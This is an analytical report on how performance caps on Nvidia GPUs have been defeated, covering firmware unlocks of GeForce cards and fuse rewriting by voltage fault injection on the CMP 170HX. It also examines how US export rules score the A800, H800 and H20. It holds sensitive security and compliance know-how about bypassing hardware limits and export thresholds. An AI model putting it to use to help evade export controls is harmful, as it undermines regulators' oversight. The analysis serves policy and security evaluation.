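Power limits explain much of the difference between the peak and the benchmarks. Tensor cores that do twice as much work per cycle use more electricity, and a card that reaches its power limit lowers its clock speed to stay within it. Among RTX 3090 owners, reported BF16 gains ranged from 25 to 67 percent, with the lowest from cards held to 225 watts. Tom's Hardware also labels the 45 percent gain on the RTX 4090 power-limited. Owners can raise the power limit with other software, but the Windows tool's developers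 warn that using both together can exceed the power and heat the card was built for.

Faster tensor cores don't make a language model write its answer faster, because memory bandwidth limits that work. The tensor cores have more to do when the model reads a prompt, because the model handles many words at once and uses each parameter many times.

Even then, only part of the work speeds up. If the capped operations take up a share *p* of the total time, and the unlock halves the time they need, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

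1 / (1 − p/2)

For a gain of 14 percent, *p* is about a quarter, and for 36 percent it is a little over half. The reported gains in prompt processing are therefore what one would expect if the capped operations had previously taken between about a quarter and half of the time. If power limits kept those operations from doubling in speed, their share must have been larger.

The results for image generation are harder to interpret. Infobae reports that users generated images 56 to 59 percent faster, but Tom's Hardware gives the same range for matrix multiplication on an RTX 3080 with extra memory, so one of them may have mislabelled the figure. Neither outlet reports a test of model training, which matters more to export policy and also relies heavily on the capped operation.

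Sources also disagree about the risk to the hardware. Hardwareluxx says the change cannot damage a card but might stop it from starting, while the developers of the RTX 20 version warn that it could cause damage.

### Cards that did not yield

The method failed on a variant of the RTX 3080 Ti with 20 gigabytes of memory, which stayed at half speed. Tom's Hardware gives no reason. The card might have an extra protection, or its firmware might differ from that of the other cards.

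Nobody has released such an unlock for the Blackwell-based RTX 50 series. The developer of the RTX 30 version calls Hopper and Blackwell "out of scope for this approach", which would also exclude Nvidia's recent data-centre chips. The team behind the Windows tool has been working on the RTX 50 series and told Tom's Hardware that those cards have "a lot more security" than it expected.

This is weak evidence that the newer chips are secure. The developers work in their spare time with the cards they and their users own, and few hobbyists own a Hopper chip. Their lists of supported cards also reflect what they chose to work on. The Windows tool, for example, does not support the GA100 die, even though Pry first found the flaw in a card that uses it, the CMP 170HX. It also fails on the RTX 2080 Ti, which other developers had already unlocked on Linux.

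The RTX 50 team's remark suggests that Nvidia strengthened its protections. This fits the changes in start-up design that Gu and colleagues noticed between generations. To learn whether those protections would hold against a government or a large company, a regulator would need specialists to attack the chips with comparable resources for months or longer.

### Can Nvidia patch cards it has already sold?

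Nvidia had not commented publicly on the unlocks by 25 October 2026, according to Infobae. The company had published a security bulletin on 30 September, before most of the press coverage. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 flaws in the display driver and its firmware, 63 of them high-severity. It is unclear whether any of them is the flaw Pry described.

Nvidia can probably correct the faulty firmware, because the chip loads it afresh instead of keeping it in read-only memory. Getting the correction onto the cards is harder. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia typically packages GPU firmware with its drivers, so an owner who wants to keep the unlock can avoid the new firmware by declining the new driver.

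Unless the chip has rollback protection, an owner who installs the corrected version can still go back to the old one, which remains in driver packages that people have already downloaded. *FAARM* (2025), a proposal for protecting the firmware of Arm's Mali GPUs, combines the maker's signature with a version check that blocks older releases. It also locks the firmware's memory after verification, so that nobody can swap the code before it runs.

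If a chip stores its minimum firmware version in fuses, a card that has already been sold gets a new minimum only when its owner runs an update that writes the fuse. Rollback protection therefore applies only to owners who have run such an update and people who buy cards that left the factory after the fix. Nvidia added the ability to revoke old firmware during the Turing and Ampere generations, but it has not said whether it could revoke the firmware behind these unlocks.

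In another dispute, Nvidia's customers quickly got around an unwelcome update. Nvidia reserves DLSS multi-frame generation, which adds extra frames between those a game has drawn, for its RTX 50 cards. When modders brought it to the RTX 40 series, Nvidia issued an update that seemed designed to stop them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia app update fails to block unofficial DLSS multi-frame generation mod* reported that they had a workaround within hours.

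In the second dispute, a new driver disabled a program that had let RTX 5090 cards draw up to 125 extra watts. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA blocca l’overclock spinto delle GeForce RTX 50* says owners could keep the extra power by staying on older drivers, and that a test version of another program still worked with the new driver. Nvidia may not have meant to block the first program. Both disputes concern ordinary software, which is easier to work around than signed firmware. But the simplest way for owners to avoid a firmware patch is also to keep the old version, unless something else forces them to update.

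Owners can come under pressure to update. New AI software eventually requires newer drivers, and a data centre that serves outside customers has a strong reason to install security fixes, of which the September bulletin alone contained dozens. Service providers can also set conditions for access. Some online games, for example, will not run unless the computer's own start-up protection is on, and the developers of the Windows tool say they cannot get around that requirement. These pressures are much weaker for an organisation that runs its own software on isolated machines, as one hiding extra computing power from a regulator may well do.

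### How the tested mode changes the legal score

One of the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) in the 2023 US export rule is 4,800. At first sight the unlock takes an RTX 4090 across it:

- Before: 165.6 × 16 = 2,650
- After: 331.6 × 16 = 5,306

But these figures cover only multiplication with 32-bit totals. The legal bit length is that of the largest input, so the length of the running total does not affect the score. The score also depends on the highest rate the maker claims, which for an RTX 4090 with its cap in place is the rate with 16-bit totals. Nvidia lists this rate in its specifications as twice the capped rate, so the score is 2 × 165.6 × 16, or about 5,300.

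On that reading, the card's score was above 4,800 from the start and the unlock does not change it. The measurements on the RTX 2080 Ti support this, because the speed with 16-bit totals was the same before and after the unlock. The unlock gives the card's owner more usable speed for AI work but does not change the chip's legal status.

The result of a test depends heavily on the mode a laboratory chooses, as the figures for the RTX 4090 show:

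| What the laboratory measures on an RTX 4090 | Score with the cap | Score after the unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate, 16-bit totals | about 5,300 | about 5,300 (expected) |
| Peak rate, 32-bit totals | 2,650 | 5,306 |
| One owner's matrix benchmark, 32-bit totals | 1,895 | 2,744 |

A laboratory that tested only 32-bit totals would put the capped card at about half its legal score and might wrongly pass it for being well below the threshold. If it used the owner's matrix benchmark, it would make the same mistake even on the unlocked card, because the power limit holds the measured speed far below the peak. To avoid this, a laboratory has to test every mode the tensor cores support and compare the fastest result with the peak calculated from the number of active units and their clock speed.

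Suppose a maker met an export limit with a similar protected setting, one that halved the rate in every mode on a chip with the RTX 4090's full speed. The chip's legal score would be about 2,650, and a thorough laboratory test would confirm it. Exploiting a flaw like the one Pry described could then double the score to about 5,300 after export, and the maker could fix the flaw only on chips whose owners accepted the update.

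## A limit held in fuses: the CMP 170HX mining card

Fuses should hold a cap more firmly than firmware, because they are permanent and contain no code with bugs an attacker could exploit. In 2021 Nvidia turned one of its most powerful dies into a cryptocurrency mining card by limiting it with fuses and firmware and by leaving some parts off the circuit board. By the end of 2026 most of these limits had failed.

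Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card went on sale on 1 September 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*. It uses the same GA100 die as the A100, then Nvidia's top data-centre GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* says Nvidia made the card from GA100 dies that had not met the A100's standard. The die has 128 SMs, of which Nvidia enables 108 on the A100 but enabled only 70 on the CMP 170HX. The package also contains tens of gigabytes of memory, but the card's owner could use only 8 or 10.

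Nvidia barely reduced the memory bandwidth, because Ethereum mining depends on it. The card reads memory at up to 1,493 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,555 for an A100. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* described a test in which the card mined at about 165 MH/s. That is about 50% faster than an RTX 3080 Ti without its limiter.

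### Programs that avoided the slow instruction

To make the card unattractive for other work, Nvidia slowed down an instruction called fused multiply-add, which performs a multiply-accumulate in a single step. Scientific and AI programs use it constantly. In 32-bit arithmetic, the card's 4,480 arithmetic units should together reach

4,480 × 2 operations × 1.41 billion cycles per second = 12.6 TFLOPS

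In October 2023, *All GB/s without FLOPS* reported a measurement of 0.39 TFLOPS, about one thirty-second of that and less than a processor from 2008 could reach. The programmer who wrote it, under the pseudonym niconiconi, had bought the card for physics simulations.

The same programmer then tried separate multiplications and additions. Using two instructions instead of one limits a program to half the peak, or 6.3 TFLOPS. The card reached almost exactly that, which suggests that Nvidia had not slowed the separate instructions.

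For some programs this was enough to nearly match an A100. The unmodified version of FluidX3D, a fluid simulator, updated 2,276 million cells per second on the card. After niconiconi changed two lines of code to avoid the slow instruction, it updated 7,681 million, 90 percent of the A100's rate. Memory bandwidth limits this kind of simulation, so the card's reduced arithmetic speed hardly mattered.

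Because niconiconi left Nvidia's driver and firmware unchanged, no protective layer failed. The cap applied to one operation, fused multiply-add, which the program could do without. Most software is much harder to change, since standard libraries contain hand-tuned routines built around that operation. Replacing it also changes how a program rounds its results.

AI programs gained less from avoiding the slow instruction. In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) ran a language model of 1.5 billion parameters on the card and calculated its expected speed by scaling an A100's results down to the card's number of SMs and memory bandwidth. Without the slow instruction, the card processed prompts at 14 to 45 percent of the expected speed, and versions of the model with shortened numbers generated answers at 50 to 78 percent. Xing attributed the slow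 prompt processing to the tensor cores, which the card apparently could not use. The popular AI framework PyTorch also remained slow, because its code is too large to rewrite easily.

Xing wanted to ease the shortage of computing power that US export controls had caused in places such as mainland China. Used cards from closed mining farms were already on sale in China, where niconiconi found them for $400 to $500.

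An inspector who ran an ordinary 32-bit speed test on this card would have concluded that it was nearly useless, even though it could run some simulations almost as fast as an A100. But the card drew only about 60 of its rated 250 watts in a standard stress test, which made niconiconi suspect a hardware fault at first. A chip that uses a quarter of its rated power under a supposedly full load probably has unused capacity, and a laboratory could easily check for this.

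### The software unlock of 2026

In 2023, niconiconi thought owners were unlikely to remove the limits by modifying the card's firmware, because Nvidia signs it. The flaw that Jon Pry described in June 2026 got around Nvidia's signing. Tom's Hardware calls the CMP 170HX unlock the best-known use of the flaw.

By July people were renting out unlocked cards. A user who tested eight of them posted the results on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. Fused multiply-add had risen from 0.39 to 12.6 TFLOPS per card. The tensor cores worked too, reaching 162.7 TFLOPS in FP16 and 171.4 in BF16. Only 8-bit arithmetic was still slow, at 44.1 trillion operations per second, even though an A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

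The 12.6 TFLOPS figure is the full peak of 70 SMs, so the software had restored the speed of the SMs that were already active without switching on any others.

It also exposed more memory, with no physical work on the card. Owners of the 8 GB version could use up to 64 GB. For the 10 GB version, Tom's Hardware reports 40 GB, while *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports 80 GB. These figures may differ partly because the extra memory did not always work. According to DonanımHaber's *100 dolarlık Nvidia ekran kartı yeniden doğdu*, 10 GB cards with Samsung memory became unstable at 80 GB, and some users found 32 or 40 GB more reliable. As with disabled SMs, an owner can't tell in advance which parts of the hidden memory are faulty.

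Buyers took the risk anyway, and Tom's Hardware reported in August that the card's second-hand price had jumped from about $250 to more than $1,000. According to the iXBT report, the earlier price was $100 to $200, and sellers were soon asking $1,500 to $2,200 for cards that were still locked and came with no guarantee of what was inside. Regulators could treat a sudden rise in the price of an old, capped chip as a warning that its cap has failed.

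The software did not remove every limit. Most of the disabled SMs stayed off, and so did the NVLink connection to other GPUs. The link to the host computer improved only from PCIe generation 1 to generation 2. It still had four lanes instead of sixteen, because Nvidia had left components for the other twelve off the circuit board. The limits that remained seem to have depended on fuses or missing parts, and those the software removed seem to have depended on firmware.

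### New values in the fuses

In November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Kate reported a way around most of the remaining restrictions. She used fault injection, briefly disturbing the chip's power supply. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* explains that this let her write fuses that Nvidia had locked. The new fuse values are permanent.

Fault injection is an old class of attack. *TID-105*, an entry in the US research organisation MITRE's catalogue of threats to embedded devices, notes that the attacker needs physical access and usually a lot of trial and error. The equipment can be cheap. Kate's custom circuit board cost $8 to $10, according to *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026). She had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model design it, so the attack may now require less electronics expertise.

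The GA100 has 16,384 fuses. They control sections of memory, individual SMs, the links to other chips and the video circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*. The table compares the 8 GB card at each stage with an A100.

| | As Nvidia sold it | After the software unlock | After fault injection | Retail A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
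| Active SMs | 70 | 70 | 120 to 126 | 108 |
| Usable memory | 8 GB | up to 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards | 40 or 80 GB |
| 16-bit speed without tensor cores (TFLOPS) | 42 | not given | 85.9 | 72.5 |
| Link to the host | PCIe 1.0, 4 lanes | PCIe 2.0, 4 lanes | PCIe 4.0, after extra work on the board | PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes |

Kate left switched off any SM that Nvidia had marked as defective. Nvidia had disabled 58 SMs on each card, and between 50 and 56 of them worked. These dies had more than enough working SMs for an A100, so if they were rejects, something else was wrong with them.

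One of the ten cards had only 64 GB of working memory, as one would expect if the 80 GB comes in five stacks of 16 GB and one stack was faulty. Ten cards are a small sample. Even if they were typical, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of cards with all 80 GB working runs from about 55 percent to more than 99 percent.

### Is the unlocked card faster than an A100?

Headlines called the unlocked card faster than an A100 because it reached 85.9 TFLOPS against the A100's 72.5, a gain of about 18 percent. Most of the gain comes from the extra SMs, since the unlocked card has 120 to 126, which is 11 to 17 percent more than the A100's 108. The result is therefore plausible, but as TechRadar points out, it comes from a single benchmark that does not use the tensor cores, which matter most for AI.

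Kate had not published a tensor test, but the July measurements allow a rough estimate. In those measurements, a software-unlocked card with 70 SMs reached 171.4 TFLOPS in BF16. If the additional SMs worked equally well, a card with 120 to 126 SMs in total would reach about 294 to 309 TFLOPS, though power limits could reduce that, as they did on the GeForce cards.

Several other features that data centres pay for were missing or unproven:

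- Error correction, which detects and repairs flipped bits in memory, was untested. It matters for training runs that last weeks, and perhaps more on this card than on most, because Nvidia never sold the extra memory as working.
- NVLink was not fully working and needed further work on the circuit board. Without it, the card is poorly suited to training a large model together with many others.
- Partitioning, which divides one GPU among several users, was also untested. A company that rents out computing would miss it, but a buyer training its own models would not.

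Tom's Hardware writes that Kate's best card has "the full feature set". TechRadar is more convincing on this point because it cites her list of what she had not tested.

For export controls, however, a missing feature matters less than the chip's score. The CMP 170HX was not designed to meet an export limit, but its TPP shows how far a cap of this kind could slip. Xing lists a peak of 50.53 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic for the card as Nvidia sold it:

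- As sold: 50.53 × 16 = 808
- After the software unlock, as measured: 171.4 × 16 = 2,742
- With 120 to 126 SMs, estimated: about 4,700 to 4,940

The last range straddles the 2023 rule's threshold of 4,800. Because the range is based on a benchmark rather than the theoretical peak, a fully unlocked card would probably exceed the threshold. A regulator who approved the card based on its speed when sold would have approved a chip that could score about six times as high once unlocked.

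### Why a fuse should only restrict

Because fuses are permanent, a designer can make a cap that is safe even from someone able to write, or "blow", them. If blowing a fuse only ever switches something off, an attacker with full control of the fuses can only make the chip slower.

Kate says the GA100 breaks this rule, and that its owner can "relax restrictions by blowing more fuses". As a simplified example of how this could work, suppose one fuse disables an SM and a second fuse cancels the first. Blowing the first fuse turns the SM off, and blowing the second turns it back on, even though the first stays blown. A maker might want such a design to correct mistakes at the factory or to decide late which product a die will become. But the cap then depends entirely on the lock that keeps owners from writing fuses, and fault injection defeated that lock.

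Nvidia cannot fix this in cards it has already sold, because the weakness is in the silicon. Kate told the company about the problem first, then published after another researcher had independently found it. Nvidia had not commented when TechRadar published its report. Nvidia claims that its Ampere generation, which includes the GA100, has countermeasures against fault injection, so either this die lacks them or they don't protect its fuses.

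Even if a chip follows the rule, an attacker can leave the fuses intact and disturb the chip as it acts on them. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) demonstrated this on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip that Tesla used in its autopilot. Nvidia had built in a start-up program for its own testing and disabled it with fuses before shipping. The researchers used fault injection to re-enable the program and run their own code at the highest privilege level. Nvidia reproduced the attack and said that newer Tegra chips have countermeasures. These may not stop a determined owner, a problem that designs meant to resist physical attack try to address.

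The Tegra attack had only a temporary effect, so an owner would have to repeat it at every startup, for instance with a small device attached to the board. Kate's method is lasting, which is convenient for the owner, but unlike the GeForce unlocks it leaves evidence. An inspector who could reliably read the fuses and compare them with the factory's record for that chip would see the change.

### The cost of unlocking a thousand cards

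According to TechRadar, Kate needs between one and 48 hours to unlock a card. Each card requires physical work and its own adjustments, and a mistake can destroy it. Unlocking 1,000 cards would take between 1,000 and 48,000 hours.

The cost of unlocking N cards is roughly

F + c × N

where F is the cost of finding a method and c the cost of applying it to one card. For an unlock that owners can download, c is close to zero. For a physical attack, c includes labour, equipment and ruined cards. This keeps most hobbyists away. It also gives a regulator more time, because capacity grows card by card instead of all at once.

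For a well-funded buyer, c may still be low enough. In November 2026, an 8 GB card cost around $3,000 and an 80 GB A100 about $20,000. If a technician costs $50 an hour and spends the full 48 hours on one card, the labour comes to $2,400, well below the $17,000 price difference. The labour would still cost less than the difference if the A100 were $11,500, the lower price that Tom's Hardware had found in August. A buyer who cannot legally obtain an A100 would presumably pay more.

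The work can also be split easily across many benches. Fifty benches running day and night could finish 1,000 cards in between one and 40 days, and between 12 and about 550 such benches could finish 100,000 cards in a year. Full-time engineers would probably automate parts of the work and get closer to the lower figures, since Kate's times come from one person working on a handful of cards.

Ken Ashe, an analyst quoted by TechRadar, said that one success is a hack, but ten repeatable cards would be infrastructure. Kate's ten cards come close to that standard, though nobody has published an independent replication. The small supply of this card is a more serious obstacle. Xing divided Nvidia's reported cryptocurrency revenue among its models using assumed shares, and estimates that Nvidia sold about 12,000 to 37,000 of these cards. An export chip that Nvidia still made in large numbers would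 not have this problem.

Physical attacks can also lead to software that works on every copy of a chip. On the Tegra X1, the predecessor of the X2, attackers used fault injection to extract the protected start-up code and then found a flaw in it. Other people could exploit that flaw without disturbing the chip's power. In the formula, the physical attack became part of F, and c fell to almost zero.

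In a similar case, researchers attacked the AMD-based computers in Tesla's cars. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* reported in 2023 that three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher had used voltage fault injection to run their own code. They said it could unlock features that Tesla sells as paid upgrades, such as heated rear seats and possibly its driver-assistance package, although they had yet to test some of these. They had to attack each car physically, using cheap, widely available hardware. But the access they gained allowed changes to the car's software that "survive reboots and updates", according to their description quoted in *Researchers Find an "Unpatchable" Jailbreak for Cloning Teslas, Unlocking Paywalled Features*. They expected that Tesla would also need physical access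 to each car to undo the attack.

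## Chips slowed for export: the A800, its successors and the wording of the US rules

About a year after the CMP 170HX went on sale, Nvidia slowed the A100, which uses the same die, to comply with an export rule and sold the slower version in China as the A800. Nvidia has since designed several more chips for China, moving the cap to different parts of the chip as the US government changed what it measured.

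### The two tests of October 2022

The rule BIS issued on 7 October 2022 restricted exports to China of chips with both a computing score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The score was an early form of total processing performance (TPP). The bandwidth was the total in both directions over all connections except those to ordinary memory. BIS would usually refuse a licence for a chip that reached both thresholds.

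The A100 reached both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry exactly 600 GB/s. Because the rule applied only to chips that reached both, Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either. To get under the computing threshold, the newer H100, at 15,832, would have had to lose more than two-thirds of its computing speed, a much greater loss to customers than slower links.

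The rule's text in the Federal Register covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the 600 GB/s rate, so a chip with slower links still needed a licence if someone could program them back to full speed. The rule had no similar wording for computing speed and relied instead on the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. A maker that slowed the processing elements and printed the lower figure would probably have complied, even if an owner could easily restore the speed.

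The rule's entry for these chips also doesn't specify who must be unable to do the programming. If this means only the chip's owner, a cap in signed firmware is enough as long as the signature check holds. If it also includes the maker, a firmware cap fails the test because Nvidia could sign a faster version at any time, so the cap would have to rely on fuses or missing hardware.

### What Nvidia said about the A800

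The A800 became public in November 2022. According to eeNews Europe, a specification from the Chinese distributor Omnisky listed 400 GB/s between chips, down from 600 GB/s for the A100, and the A800 otherwise appeared compatible with the A100. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Euronews, 2022), a phrase that closely follows the wording of the rule.

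Nvidia gave no technical detail with the statement and declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* attributed the guarantee to the A800's "hardware", but that word does not appear in the quotation. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* guessed that Nvidia had used a lock like the Lite Hash Rate limiter on its gaming cards. That would have been a poor precedent, since NiceHash had defeated the limiter on most of those cards six months earlier.

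The A100 has 12 NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each, and eight of them provide the A800's 400 GB/s. So Nvidia probably switched off four links and left the others at full speed. Kate's work on the CMP 170HX showed that fuses on this die control its links to other chips, so Nvidia could have used them to make the change permanent. But firmware can also switch off links, and the published statements do not show which method Nvidia used.

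If the cap is in fuses, Nvidia's claim was probably true in a narrow sense, because no program could have restored the links by itself. But the claim does not cover physical attacks. Kate worked on mining cards, not A800s, and did not get NVLink fully working, but a fuse-based cap on the A800 may depend on the same lock that her fault injection defeated.

### Why the absence of a published unlock proves little

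The unlocks that became public in 2026 were for gaming and mining cards, not for the A800 or its successors, the H800 and H20.

How much comfort a regulator should take from this depends on how likely the owner of an unlocked chip would be to tell anyone. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that somebody has unlocked a given chip, and that this person would publish the fact with probability *r*. If nobody publishes anything, the chance that an unlock exists falls to

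0.3 × (1 − r) / (1 − 0.3 × r)

Hobbyists enjoy publishing their work, so *r*, the probability that a successful bypass would become public, could be high for a gaming card. If it is 0.9, the absence of a published bypass lowers the chance that one exists from 30 percent to about 4 percent. A Chinese cloud company with 10,000 export chips would have strong reasons to keep a bypass secret, because publicity would bring a firmware fix, tighter rules and perhaps an end to its supply. If *r* is 0.1 for those chips, the chance falls only to about 28 percent.

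The numbers are invented, but the two cases do differ. The A800's owners had only a modest reason to try to undo the cap. It cut their interconnect bandwidth by a third, and they could recover much of the lost time in software.

### How software can make up for slow links

Nvidia used the same approach for the H800 as for the A800, making a version of the H100 with links below the 600 GB/s threshold (Fortune, 2023). The H800's NVLink connections carry 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100, so a data exchange limited by these links takes 2.25 times as long on the H800.

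How much that slows training depends on whether the chips can calculate while they wait for data. Suppose one training step needs 80 milliseconds of calculation, plus data exchange between chips that takes 20 milliseconds on an H100 and 45 on an H800. If the chips calculate first and exchange data afterwards, the step takes 100 milliseconds on an H100 and 125 on an H800. If the software overlaps the two completely, the step takes 80 milliseconds on either chip, even with the H800's cap still in place, because the exchange finishes before the calculation does.

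The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it did this in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the training of a model with 671 billion parameters on 2,048 H800s. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months with every chip in use. The model consists largely of many small networks called experts, and each piece of text goes to only a few of them. The experts are on different chips in different servers, so the chips must exchange data constantly. If the chips had not calculated while exchanging data, they would have spent about as long on the exchanges as on the calculations.

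DeepSeek's engineers changed the software in three main ways:

- They arranged the order of work so that most of the exchange happened during calculation.
- They allowed each piece of text to visit experts in at most four servers. The data crossed the slow network between servers once, and NVLink then passed it on within each server.
- They did many calculations with 8-bit numbers, which also halved the size of some of the data that the chips sent.

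*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, adds that its engineers avoided splitting single multiplications across several chips during training. That technique needs very fast links and would have run inefficiently on the H800.

These changes tied up 20 of the 132 SMs on each H800 for communication, leaving about 15 percent of the chip's SMs unavailable for calculation. Engineers also had to write unusually low-level code. DeepSeek would have needed much of the same software on H100s, because the network between servers, which the US rule had not slowed, was only about a third as fast in practice as the capped NVLink. DeepSeek published no comparison with an H100 cluster, so its account doesn't show how much time it lost to the cap.

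The account does show that a company could train a leading model despite slow links, without breaking any protective layer. Similarly, niconiconi's fluid simulations avoided the slow instruction on the CMP 170HX. An inspector would have found the caps on DeepSeek's H800s intact.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". IFP also points out that Chinese companies could buy H800s freely for nearly seven months.

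### What changed in October 2023

On 17 October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published its account, BIS announced new criteria that dropped the link-speed (transfer-rate) test from the main entry for AI chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) based the new rule on public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the earlier rule's effect. In the Federal Register, BIS wrote more specifically that it had learned that chips outside the 2022 rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The A800 and H800 fit that description well because they kept the computing speed of their originals.

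Computing speed alone could now bring a chip under control. BIS also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area is the total area of all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which all recent AI chips use. BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting around a per-chip limit by combining many small chips. A small, modern die can have a low TPP but a high density.

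The rule sorts chips as follows for exports to China:

| Use for which the maker designs or markets the chip | TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 4,800 or more | any | A licence, which BIS will presumably refuse |
| Data centres | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | The same |
| Data centres | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS, which can object |
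| Data centres | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | The same |
| Other uses, such as gaming | 4,800 or more | any | The same |
| Other uses, such as gaming | below 4,800 | any | Nothing under this entry |

BIS reviews an advance notice for 25 days. If it objects, the exporter cannot use this simpler route.

BIS also changed which bit length counts. The 2022 text took the longest input or output of an operation, while the 2023 text takes only the inputs to the multiplication. This affects the GeForce cards with the half-speed limit. On the older wording, a calculation with 16-bit inputs and 32-bit totals arguably counted as a 32-bit operation. The RTX 4090's score in that mode would have been 165.6 × 32 = 5,299 with the cap and 331.6 × 32 = 10,611 after the unlock. The new wording makes the unlock irrelevant to the score. (The 2022 rule did not cover the card in either state, because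 its connections are much too slow.)

### How the rules treat switched-off silicon

The word "programmable" disappeared along with the transfer-rate test. The 2023 entry for AI chips does not mention disabled or slowed units. The score is based on the highest theoretically possible rate, added up over all processing units on the chip. Although that might seem to include units the maker has switched off, the rule relies on the maker's highest published claim, as the 2022 rule did, so in practice the score describes the chip as sold and leaves out how fast it could be made to run.

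The performance density measure is even more favourable to hidden capacity. Its definition includes "all die area" of the relevant dies, with no exception for parts that do not work. A disabled SM therefore lowers the density, because it adds to the area but not to the TPP.

This gives a maker a reason to slow down a large chip rather than make a smaller one. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19. If Nvidia made a smaller die from the same building blocks, TPP and area would shrink together and the density would stay at about 19. That is far above 5.92, so a data-centre version would be free of restrictions only if its TPP were below 1,600. This would limit the die to about 82 square millimetres, a tenth of the original.

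If Nvidia instead kept the full die and slowed it down, the chip could have a TPP of just under 2,400. Its density would then be about 2.9, under the relevant limit of 3.2. The rule therefore allows a chip with a lot of hidden capacity to be almost 50 percent faster than a small chip with nothing to unlock. BIS probably did not intend this, since it introduced the density measure to deal with large purchases of small chips.

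BIS did ask, in the same document, about caps that would be harder to remove. It invited proposals for chips that could work together in small groups but not in the large clusters that train the most capable models. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely among themselves but could send or receive no more than 1 GB/s across the boundary of the set. The chips would identify each other by cryptographic signature, with keys in tamper-proof hardware. BIS offered to consider exempting chips with designs that were difficult to circumvent.

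Such a cap would limit chips to one four-hundredth of the A800's rate. Overlapping data exchange with calculation helps only while the exchange takes less time than the calculation, so with most training methods the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

### The H20 and the gaming cards

After October 2023 Nvidia had to cut computing speed, and produced the H20. The table lists the chips that Nvidia has made or considered for China, with figures from Nvidia's specifications and press reports.

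| Chip | Full-speed version | Main reduction | Probable hidden capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Links of 400 GB/s instead of 600 | Four of 12 links |
| H800 | H100 | Links of 400 GB/s instead of 900 | Ten of 18 links |
| H20 | H100 | 148 TFLOPS at 16 bits instead of 989.5 | Most of the tensor-core speed |
| RTX 4090 D | RTX 4090 | 114 SMs instead of 128 | Some or all of the missing 14 SMs |
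| RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 | About 29 percent less AI speed | The missing AI speed |
| RTX 5090 D v2 | RTX 5090 | 24 GB of memory instead of 32, and a narrower memory connection | Part of the memory connection |
| B30A (not released) | B300 | One die instead of two | None from the missing die |

The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which an exporter would have had to notify BIS. Its density of 2.9 is also under the limit. Nvidia designed the chip to fit closely within the rule, which allows a large die if it is slowed enough.

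Disabled SMs explain only part of the reduction. The H20 keeps about two-thirds of the H100's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs outside the tensor cores. If Nvidia had only switched off SMs, tensor speed would also have fallen by about a third. It fell by 85 percent, so Nvidia must also have slowed or disabled tensor cores in the SMs that remain active. Nvidia has not published where this limit is set.

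IFP estimates that the H20 outperforms the H100 by 20 percent at inference, the running of finished models. This is probably because its memory bandwidth is 19 percent higher, at 4.0 trillion bytes per second compared with 3.35 trillion. The H20's links also run at the full 900 GB/s, since the 2023 criteria no longer counted link speed.

IFP wanted BIS to add memory bandwidth to its criteria because developers had begun to use inference to improve models as well as to run them, by generating training data and letting models practise on tasks. IFP also argued that buyers were probably breaking a separate rule against using such chips in supercomputers in China. Shortly after IFP published its analysis in 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had intervened on those grounds. The government later relented and promised licences.

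By then China already had roughly a million H20s, on IFP's estimate, and Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million more, so the H20's cap matters more than any other export chip's. If owners could download a way to restore the H100's full tensor speed, a million H20s would gain as much peak computing speed as about 850,000 H100s provide. The real gain would be smaller, because some of the disabled units are probably defective and the H20's power limit is well below the H100's. But even doubling the speed of that many chips would matter more than anything owners have gained from unlocking mining cards.

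Nvidia has taken the same approach with gaming cards, for which the 2023 threshold is 4,800. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300. For China, Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D, which has 114 SMs enabled instead of 128 and scores about 4,720. The GeForce unlock also works on this card but does not restore the missing SMs.

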